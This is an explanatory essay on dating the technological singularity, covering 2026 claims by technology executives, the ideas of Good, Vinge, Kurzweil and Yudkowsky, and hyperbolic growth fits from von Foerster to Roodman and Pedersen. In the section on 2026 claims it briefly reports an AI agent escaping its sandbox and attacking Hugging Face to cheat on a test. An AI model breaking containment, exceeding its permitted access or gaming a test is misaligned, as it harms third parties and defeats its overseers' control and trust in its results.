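# Dating and measuring the technological singularity, and the comparison of machine with human cognitive output

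## What "the singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a supposed rapid transition after which machine intelligence drives progress faster than people can follow. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite answer, as 1/x does at x = 0 and the equations of gravity do at the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, gave the term most of its present meaning, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it widely known with a book in 2005. Writers have since used it for at least three things: a growth curve that becomes infinite on a certain date, a limit beyond which nobody can forecast, and an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines repeatedly improve themselves. Whether anyone can date the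 singularity, or tell that it has started, depends on which meaning they use.

### The claims of 2026

Until recently, people who used the word usually put the event in the future. During 2026 the heads of several technology companies began placing it in the present. The first was Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla and SpaceX. In January he wrote that "we have entered the Singularity" and named 2026 as its year (quoted in Electrek, 2026). He posted both lines on X, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Explaining his reasons on the *Moonshots* podcast the same month, he called the singularity a point of no return, like an event horizon (the boundary around a black hole from which nothing comes back), and pointed to exponential growth in AI through better algorithms, chips and data (LaPresse, 2026).

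Musk cited different evidence in February and July. In February he pointed to a social network on which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, talk to one another, and called it the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In July he pointed to a run of recent advances that included a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Electrek also noted that Musk had predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) would arrive by 2025, and had moved the date to 2026 when it did not. His bad record on dates is a reason to want evidence beyond his word, though it doesn't make the present claim false.

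Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He supported this mostly with personal history. A decade ago, he and his colleagues talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it themselves (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The interview came out shortly after an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove Altman's point. He said a singularity would require both a loss of control and an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The agent was pursuing a task people had given it, and OpenAI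 was able to shut it down.

The payments company Stripe had by then been counting the days for months. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, its chief executive Patrick Collison said he had opened the event the day before by proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity". He counted 1 January as the first day, so the event opened on 29 April. In August he and his brother John gave the same starting date in a letter to investors, which a third executive also signed and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) brought to public notice. Stripe (2026) admitted in the letter that the term was fuzzy and perhaps overworked. It had "decided" on the date because it saw a large inflection in long-run trends. Its one example was a huge increase in the rate at which people start firms.

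That is evidence of some change, since Stripe handles more than a quarter of new incorporations in Delaware and sees firm creation early. But any cheap and useful tool could cause a jump in new firms, so the jump does not show whether machines are designing better machines. Stripe also sells its services to new firms and to AI companies, and the same letter announced its largest acquisition, OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to different AI models. The Collisons' date is best read as a working assumption about business conditions.

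According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has said more cautiously that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that it is still ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term and prefers "the AI exponential".

The most developed case came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, published the text. He defined the singularity as a future in which AI raises the pace of overall scientific and technical progress so drastically that people struggle to keep up, and said that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He listed these grounds:

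- In mathematics, AI systems had proposed solutions to long-standing problems, among them the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, often supplying the core insight.
- In biology, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates.
- In robotics, AI systems could increasingly run laboratory equipment by remote control.
- At Anthropic, researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

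Clark's definition concerns the speed of science as a whole, but his list doesn't measure that speed. He began by observing that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown, so the natural evidence would be a sign that this trend had turned. He instead offered a set of striking results and a count of code, which is an input to research. His description of the scientific results was also more cautious than his headline. He called them the first signs that AI systems "may be capable" of work at the frontier.

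A more striking result came a month later, on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude model, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote its 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted the proof, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts. A week later Carl Franzen, in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), wrote that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but granted that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

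Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, connected the same news to a more definite claim, that AI is producing new knowledge and people are using some of it to build better AI. One of his examples is OpenAI's October proof about matrix multiplication, the operation on which AI models spend most of their computing. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n raised to some exponent, and the proof lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. But such theorems describe what happens as matrices grow without limit, and the earlier record-holding methods had overheads so large that nobody runs them on real chips. The example therefore shows AI finding out something about the arithmetic it depends on, but doesn't yet show a faster or better model. Bauschard warned that several of his other examples had not been independently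 checked, and Understanding AI left open whether this kind of skill extends beyond mathematics and code.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that nobody knows what the word means. This seems a fair criticism of Altman, but it is less fair to Musk, who gave a definition of sorts. Clark later gave a clear one. But the definitions differ, and so do the critics' tests. Someone could therefore accept every fact in these disputes and still not know who was right. Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered no because AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter, while Jackson answered no because the agents did not choose their own goals.

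### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The word entered the subject in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The remark doesn't mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes close to every possible value. Both men would have known the term, but nobody can now say whether von Neumann meant it that precisely.

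In 1965 Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion" without calling it a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

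Good's deadline passed, but that is better evidence of how hard the first machine is to build than of what would follow it. The more serious question about his argument is whether improvement would then speed up. A machine better than people at design will find improvements, but each may be harder to find than the last, which could slow progress.

Vinge joined the two ideas in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He developed the idea in his 1993 essay, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Most later uses of the word go back to that essay.

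Vinge started with four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. The link between person and computer might become so close that the user could reasonably be called superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one of them has to work.

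Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because the first three routes depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. The writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, but the range he gave runs to 2030.

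The window depends on a comparison between computers and brains that Vinge acknowledged was loose. At a 1992 workshop he described, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority thought single neurons might do far more than people assumed, in which case the shortfall could be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months from 1992, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or fifteen years, which gives 2007. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or fifty years, which gives 2042. The choice of brain estimate therefore moves the date by 35 years. Vinge also expected software to be the hard part, with many false starts, so that the machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well past the brain.

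The third step concerns speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be as far ahead of us as we are of animals. They could also work on creating more intelligent minds, so the next advance should take less time than the last. This is Good's loop, which Vinge quoted and endorsed. He expected it to start suddenly and probably surprise even the researchers involved, and he wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

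The last step gave the event its name. Vinge called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued for this without a proof, drawing on two things: the trouble science-fiction writers were having as their most careful extrapolations ran into an opaque wall, and a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind that runs faster, while a "strongly superhuman" one differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he doubted that a dog's mind, even sped up enormously, would reach a human insight in a thousand years of dog life. If our successors exceed us as we exceed dogs, we can forecast their actions about as well as a dog can forecast ours.

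This argument has some merit, but it proves less than Vinge wanted. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can still predict who will win. Similarly, we might be unable to predict a superhuman mind's inventions but able to predict, for example, that it will need energy. Vinge himself made many general predictions of this kind. He expected that, as the singularity approached, automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs and new ideas would spread ever faster. He also predicted that, if the singularity were not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the design work, and a golden age without further progress would follow.

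In his essay, Vinge called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity", whereas he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge argued, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Clark quoted Vinge in Bangkok but defined the singularity as progress too fast for people to keep up with. That definition leaves out superhuman intelligence, so it is closer to von Neumann's.

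The second passage concerns human-computer teams, which Vinge thought a much easier route than pure AI. He evidently did not think that beating people at a hard test was enough, because he wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he did not conclude that the singularity had begun. This weakens the argument that a mathematician with Claude, proving what no mathematician had managed to prove alone, is just what he had in mind.

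### Kurzweil's dates and Yudkowsky's three schools

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a wide public. He used it for a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. People often confuse the two dates. He called the second the singularity, and derived it by comparing computing power with that of all human brains. Fair Observer writes that Kurzweil placed a moment of transcendence fifteen years after the singularity, which seems to attach the word to the earlier date.

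Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict, which is closer to Vinge's idea. Kurzweil made his predictions by extending smooth curves, and he continued them past 2045 with nothing in their shape to distinguish that year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, sorted out this confusion in a short essay of 2007, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. He distinguished:

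- **Accelerating change**, Kurzweil's school. People expect the future to change about as fast as the recent past did, but technology feeds on itself and speeds up. In its strong form, the school holds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, so that one can date future technologies from them.
- **The event horizon**, Vinge's school. Once minds smarter than human ones shape the future, it becomes stranger than any future that people alone would make. The strong form adds that nobody can know anything about it in advance.
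- **The intelligence explosion**, Good's school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. In the strong form the loop is powerful enough to run away, like a nuclear chain reaction, until it meets some physical limit.

Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions can support one another but the strong ones contradict one another. Using a smooth curve to date events in the late twenty-first century involves making predictions that the strong event horizon rules out. It also assumes that the arrival of superhuman minds won't change the curve's slope, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion. Musk did something similar on *Moonshots* when he used exponential growth as evidence for an event horizon, since exponential growth is among the most predictable kinds of growth.

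### Three shapes of growth

Much of the argument over dates depends on which kind of curve a quantity follows. Three kinds matter here, and each example below starts at 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 24 | 39 | 56 | 72 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 | infinite |

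**Exponential growth** has a constant percentage rate and so a fixed doubling time, here one year. The formula is 2^t, where t is the number of years. The value becomes enormous but is finite on every date. The curve also has no special point. If you rescale the vertical axis, years 0 to 4 look exactly like years 4 to 8, and at any moment the past looks flat and the future looks steep.

**Logistic growth** looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. This row uses the formula 100/(1 + 99 × 2^−t). Its values round to the same numbers as the exponential row through year 2, and in year 3 they differ by only about 6 per cent, which is less than the error in many measurements of technology. Early data therefore cannot show whether growth will level off.

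**Hyperbolic growth** has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. With the formula 8/(8 − t), the first doubling takes four years, the second two years, the third one year, the fourth six months, and so on. These periods add up to eight years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 8, where the formula becomes infinite. The percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, from 12.5 per cent a year at the start to 25 per cent once the quantity has doubled. Mathematicians call the infinite point a pole, and this is the only one of the three curves with a singularity in the mathematical sense. It is also the slowest of the three for most of the period, and it overtakes the exponential less than two weeks before the end.

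Each meaning of the singularity therefore calls for different evidence. If the singularity is a pole, the evidence must be a long record of some quantity whose doubling time has been shrinking, because exponential growth, however fast, never produces a pole. The predicted date is the point at which the fitted curve goes to infinity.

If the singularity is a failure of forecasts, detecting it requires collecting forecasts and scoring them. The sign would be that even competent people's predictions go wrong at shorter and shorter range. Bauschard emphasizes the three months between August, when Anthropic reported a partial result on the Riemann Hypothesis and said plainly that it had not proved the whole hypothesis, and November, when the full proof appeared. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is a single case that he picked after the event. Forecasts may also fail because the forecasters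 are bad at their job.

If the singularity is an intelligence explosion, we should measure how much AI systems speed up AI research and whether each round of improvement makes the next come sooner. Axios reported in August that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build stronger successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing centres. Stripe's inflection in firm creation fits none of the three meanings very well, because an upward break in a trend is compatible with all the curves in the table and with a one-off jump to a higher level.

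### From a point to a process

Vinge's singularity was a single event with a clear before and after. Most claims made in 2026 describe a process already under way, and Altman did much to bring about this change in meaning. *The Gentle Singularity*, his June 2025 essay, argued that the transformation would come gradually, as each new capability became routine. Fortune (2025) read the title as putting him in the "slow takeoff" camp, takeoff being the moment when AI begins to improve itself. He stated explicitly that AI was not yet improving itself without people. He also predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems able to arrive at novel insights, and this has held up well, at least in mathematics.

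Altman has also described the whole course of things as "one crazy exponential". Dates on an exponential differ only in how large the numbers have become. If the singularity is the curve itself, we have been in it for as long as the curve has run, which might mean since the first computers or since the industrial revolution. Saying that we are in it *now* requires some further fact about the present, which the phrase doesn't supply. The Collisons, by contrast, present their date, New Year's Day, as a choice.

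The gradual version has a reasonable case. Technologies usually spread slowly even when inventions come quickly, and people inside a transition may not notice a boundary. Historians do not doubt that the industrial revolution happened, though it has no first day. But they can point to changes in the course of output, wages and patents, and they more or less agree on what they are looking for. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that if daily life still seems normal and people remain in control, as in Altman's version, anybody can treat each new capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. Because any progress would confirm it, Altman's version is of little use for dating the singularity.

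People who want a date from someone with less at stake often turn to expert surveys and forecasting platforms, but these estimate when human-level AI will arrive, not when a singularity will. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the medians in late July 2026 were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, but both definitions are less demanding than the institute's.

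## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

An older method than surveying people is to fit a hyperbolic curve to past growth and find the date when the curve reaches infinity. Researchers have tried this with world population, economic output and, more recently, measures of AI. The best-known attempt used population and arrived at Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, so we can check what the method got right and wrong.

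### How an equation produces a date

Take a population N whose percentage growth rate rises in proportion to N, as in the hyperbolic row of the earlier table. The yearly increase is then proportional to N times N:

increase per year = N²/K, where K is a constant.

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/N, which you can think of as each person's share of the planet. When N rises by a small amount, 1/N falls by that amount divided by N². Since the yearly increase is N²/K, the N² cancels, and 1/N falls by 1/K every year however large the population is. Anything that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero. Call the date when it does so t0. Before then 1/N = (t0 − t)/K, which is the same as

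N = K/(t0 − t).

At t0 each person's share is zero, so the number of people is infinite.

More generally, the growth rate might rise with some other power of N, say N^(1/k). The yearly increase is then proportional to N^(1 + 1/k), N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line over time, and the solution is N = K/(t0 − t)^k. N reaches infinity at a finite date, t0, whenever the exponent 1 + 1/k is above 1. If the exponent is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

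The growth rate on this curve is always k/(t0 − t), so anyone who knows k can calculate the date from the current growth rate. If k = 1 and growth is 2 per cent a year, the pole is fifty years away. Each doubling takes a fixed share of the time left, which is half when k = 1.

Growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity on a finite date. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) works through a case where the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity, so doubling times shrink forever but the quantity is finite on every date. A predicted singularity date therefore depends on a fairly exact claim about how the growth rate varies with size.

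### Doomsday on a Friday

The 2026 date comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They began by objecting to the logistic curve, which biologists used for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. In those populations, crowding makes individuals compete for food, so growth slows. They argued that people can communicate and so can form coalitions against nature, which might let a larger human population live better and grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with N^(1/k), where N is the population, and estimated k from the data.

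They found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after throwing out those that seemed to copy one another, and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. They then chose the values that made the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible:

- t0 = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10^11, give or take 0.14 × 10^11
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

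Estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent, a close fit for a three-parameter formula covering two thousand years. Since k is almost 1, the simple case derived above nearly applies.

The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on about 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so naming the day was a joke. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster wanted to show that growth of this kind had to stop somehow, and did not believe that the population would become infinite. He proposed that people stop the growth deliberately with a "peoplo-stat", for example by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

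The table compares the formula with the actual population. For the early years, it uses the dates at which the population reached each billion, taken from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
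| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

The formula predicted population quite well for forty years, but then became badly wrong. It gives a population of about nine trillion a week before doomsday.

Anyone watching the growth rate could have seen by the 1980s that the formula's central assumption had failed, even though the population totals still seemed to fit the formula into the 1990s. The formula implied a growth rate of 1.5 per cent in 1960, 1.7 per cent in 1968 and 14 per cent by 2020. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the actual rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Because growth was at first faster than the formula implied, the population rose above the curve, and the slowdown did not show in the totals until the curve overtook the population some time between 1987 and 1999.

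That assumption was that better conditions lead to more people. For most of history they did, since new ways to grow wheat or raise sheep mostly fed more people. In the last century or so the pattern reversed in most of the world, and women had fewer children as living standards rose. Von Foerster could not have predicted this reversal from two thousand years of population totals.

### The successors

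The economist Michael Kremer gave the idea a firmer basis in 1993, building on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee. First, each person has some chance of inventing something useful, and everybody can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Second, better technology lets the same land support a larger population. Third, in a world where most people live near subsistence, the population grows until it reaches the new limit. Together, these steps make the population growth rate rise with population, as von Foerster had assumed. Kremer tested the model statistically, using population estimates going back a million years. He contributed a mechanism more than a date, and the mechanism shows how the pattern can end, because the third step fails once richer people stop having more children.

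Robin Hanson, also an economist, described similar history in 2000 without a pole. He treated world output over two million years as the sum of several exponentials, which roughly correspond to the spread of toolmaking, farming and industry. If £1,000 grows at 1 per cent a year and £1 grows at 10 per cent, the total grows at about 1 per cent for decades, but after 150 years it grows at nearly 10 per cent because the second sum is now much larger. The total's growth rate rises almost tenfold even though each sum grows at a constant rate. Hanson used the spacing of past growth modes to project the next one, and suggested that the economy would then double in a matter of days. So few transitions are weak evidence for that projection, but his model shows that one can fit the acceleration in the record without output becoming infinite on any date.

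The most careful attempt is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) by David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of gross world product, the total value of what the world produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Earlier authors had mostly fitted a smooth curve to such data. Roodman built chance into the growth process itself, so that an event such as an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Output became infinite before 3000 BCE in one of twenty simulated histories, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE.

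In Roodman's preferred fit, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, which makes k about 1.8. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated paths become infinite by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way. In the fitted model, the chance of avoiding an infinite economy is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make one possible but avoidable. He recognised that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics, and reports that if the model also lets the economy affect its natural resources, the infinities disappear and explosion can turn into collapse.

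Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each observation and checking how unusual that observation was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulated paths. The four values since 1990 were all low. A smooth curve with his exponent and a pole in 2047 would have had the economy growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7 per cent a year. To return to the curve by 2037, it would have to grow by about 11 per cent a year from 2019.

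Roodman's best argument for taking the acceleration seriously anyway is that in standard growth models, once every input can respond to output, steady growth almost never happens unless the modeller assumes it. The century or two of steady growth in rich countries may therefore be the exception. A colleague replied, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, that the most plausible models explain this steady growth. If ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs an exponentially growing population. Growth would accelerate only if more output also produced more people, which no longer happens. I find the reply more convincing about the past than about the future, since it leaves open what happens if something other than people can supply the ideas.

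In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) plotted 1/N, where N is population, from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If growth is hyperbolic with k = 1, 1/N should decline in a straight line. It does so only from about 1700 to 2000, and that line, extended, reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 a much slower curve fits, and after 2000 the points bend away from the line and never reach zero. On this reading, von Foerster's law held for only three centuries, not the whole two thousand years. Yakovenko links those three centuries of growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

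Yakovenko's revised formula replaces the pole with a peak, with population reaching a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and falling to 5.8 billion by 2062. The maximum already looks doubtful, because at the average pace of 2000 to 2023 the population would have passed it in 2025. The 2062 figure follows largely from his choice of formula, which is nearly symmetrical around the peak, because the data up to 2023 contain no decline to which the formula could be fitted.

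### Why the date keeps moving

These are some of the dates that researchers have drawn from similar records:

| Fit | Data | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s | 2026.9 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and economic series to about 2000 | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

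Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, gives 2037 as the date when the population curve reaches infinity, though he says growth began to depart from the curve around 1950.

One reason for the spread is that a later pole with a larger exponent k gives nearly the same curve over the past. Johansen and Sornette tried poles at 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the same population data, and the exponent moved from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14. Fitting both numbers at once gave 2078 and an exponent of 1.9. They called direct fitting "highly degenerate", meaning that many different answers fit about equally well. They reached 2052 only after adding to the curve waves that get shorter as the pole approaches. An online demonstration, *End of the world in 2026?*, lets readers adjust the numbers and gives 2100 with k = 1.17 as another reasonable fit.

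Yakovenko rules out 2040 and 2050 as dates for the pole, where the hyperbola reaches infinity, but his reason depends on how he smooths the curve there. His smoothed curve always lies below the hyperbola, so it can fit the recent data only if the hyperbola lies above them. With a pole in 2040 or 2050, the hyperbola is too low.

The predicted date also depends heavily on the latest data. With k = 1, the time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate. At the 1968 peak of 2.1 per cent, this gave 48 years, or a pole in 2016. By 2020 growth was about 1 per cent, which gave 100 years, or a pole in 2120. The date had moved later by an average of two years for every year that passed. A fit to the whole record gives a more stable date because the older data constrain the curve, but it fits the recent data poorly.

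Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, illustrate the point about recent data with an example from the 1960 paper, but they misread it. They write that Charlemagne, with the figures available in his day, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one 30 years ahead. Von Foerster and colleagues put doomsday in 2026 and claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

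Even when read correctly, the example shows that the method is weak. If we place the three rulers at 800, 1600 and 1800, their errors are between an eighth and a quarter of the time remaining. The forecast gets more precise mostly because the date gets closer. Since there was no doomsday, these forecasts could only be close to the 1960 extrapolation of the same curve. A rising hyperbola also has its pole after the last data point by construction, so anyone who fits one will get a future date.

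Bellina and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the pole comes from treating growth as perfectly smooth. In a smooth equation, a newborn adds to the growth rate immediately. If we instead update the population once a year, starting from the formula's 26.6 billion in 2020 and adding N²/K each time, the total at the start of 2027 is about 147 billion, when the smooth version has already become infinite. The yearly total later becomes absurdly large, but it is always finite. Real populations and economies also grow in steps, so the infinity results from approximating that growth as smooth.

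### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026 the method reached AI, half as a joke. Cam Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) that a dollar buys
- the time between releases of leading models
- the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI over the past twelve months
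- the share of code written by Copilot, a programming assistant

Pedersen fitted a separate hyperbola to each of the five series, letting the height and stretch vary but requiring all five curves to share one pole. The pole date that gave the best overall fit was always the latest date the search allowed, whether that was 2100 or 3000.

This happens because a hyperbola is almost straight when its pole is far away. Over a five-year record, the slope of the curve quadruples if the pole lies ten years after the start of the record, rises by 11 per cent if it lies a hundred years after, and rises by 1 per cent if it lies a thousand years after. So when a series is straight or bends downward, moving the pole further away always improves the fit a little.

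To solve this, Pedersen tested each series separately and kept only those whose best fit had a pole at a finite date. Only the count of papers on emergence qualified, and its pole fell on a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the date returned to the edge of the search range. After a reader noticed that three of the exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because the scores had no influence on it. The Copilot series had only two data points, which a hyperbola of this kind can fit perfectly.

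Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people were getting excited at an accelerating one. The remark about people is fair as a joke about the paper count, but the claim about machines doesn't follow. An exam score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it could never reach infinity however good the models became. Pedersen also took logarithms of the tokens-per-dollar figures before fitting them, and a straight line in logarithms means exponential growth, which few people would call constant improvement.

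Even the one surviving date is weaker than it looks, because the test detects only an upward bend, which exponentials also have. The exponential row of the earlier table has the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and its slope rises sixteenfold in four years. A hyperbola whose slope rises by the same factor has its pole at year 5.3 and passes close to all five values. Pedersen's procedure would therefore give a singularity date for exponential data, which have no singularity.

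### Curves with a ceiling

Other researchers have fitted AI's growth with curves that level off. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and modelled the total as the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research. In their fit, the third wave, deep learning, grows fastest in the middle of 2024 and flattens out between 2035 and 2040. They concluded that the singularity is unlikely to come soon without a new theoretical breakthrough.

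The three logistics fit the total count very closely, but so does a power law with waves, the kind of formula Johansen and Sornette had used, which has a critical date built into it. The comparison used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The logistics scored 168.55 and the power law 168.88, which is no meaningful difference. A plain exponential did far worse, at 443.68. Models with a ceiling had a clearer lead on the count of systems from universities, but the total count gave little basis for choosing between levelling off and heading towards a critical date.

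The ceiling is also an extrapolation. A logistic curve grows fastest at its midpoint, which here falls in 2024, but the data end in 2023. The researchers therefore estimated the ceiling before they had observed the third wave slowing down. Their formula also allows for a fourth wave. If each new wave is larger and quicker than the last, a sum of logistic curves can keep accelerating as long as new waves arrive.

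Jin and colleagues checked their result using the number of AI papers posted to a large preprint server between 2008 and 2023, and again found a midpoint around 2024 and a decline from about 2035. Pedersen counted papers on the same server, though on a narrower topic, and fitted a curve that reaches infinity in 2034. The two forecasts differ mainly because Jin and colleagues started with a formula that has an upper limit, while Pedersen started with one that goes to infinity at a finite date.

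More data of the same kind would not have helped much. Early on, a logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential, whether we compare their levels or their growth rates. If a technology started out growing at 40 per cent a year and has reached a twentieth of its ceiling, its growth rate has dropped only to 38 per cent. To notice this, we would need to measure growth to within a couple of percentage points, and a count of "well-known" AI systems depends too much on who is counting to be that precise. The curves usually become easy to tell apart only after the event we wanted to predict has begun.

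### The pole as the end of a regime

People who fit these curves know that nothing becomes infinite, and they usually defend the curves by saying that the pole marks the end of a regime. Johansen and Sornette compare it to a phase transition, such as water freezing. They treat the mathematical singularity as an idealisation, but also as a sign of an approaching abrupt change in how the system behaves. They noted that population growth had peaked around 1970, about eighty years before their pole. Because eighty years is only 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied, they thought the transition had probably begun.

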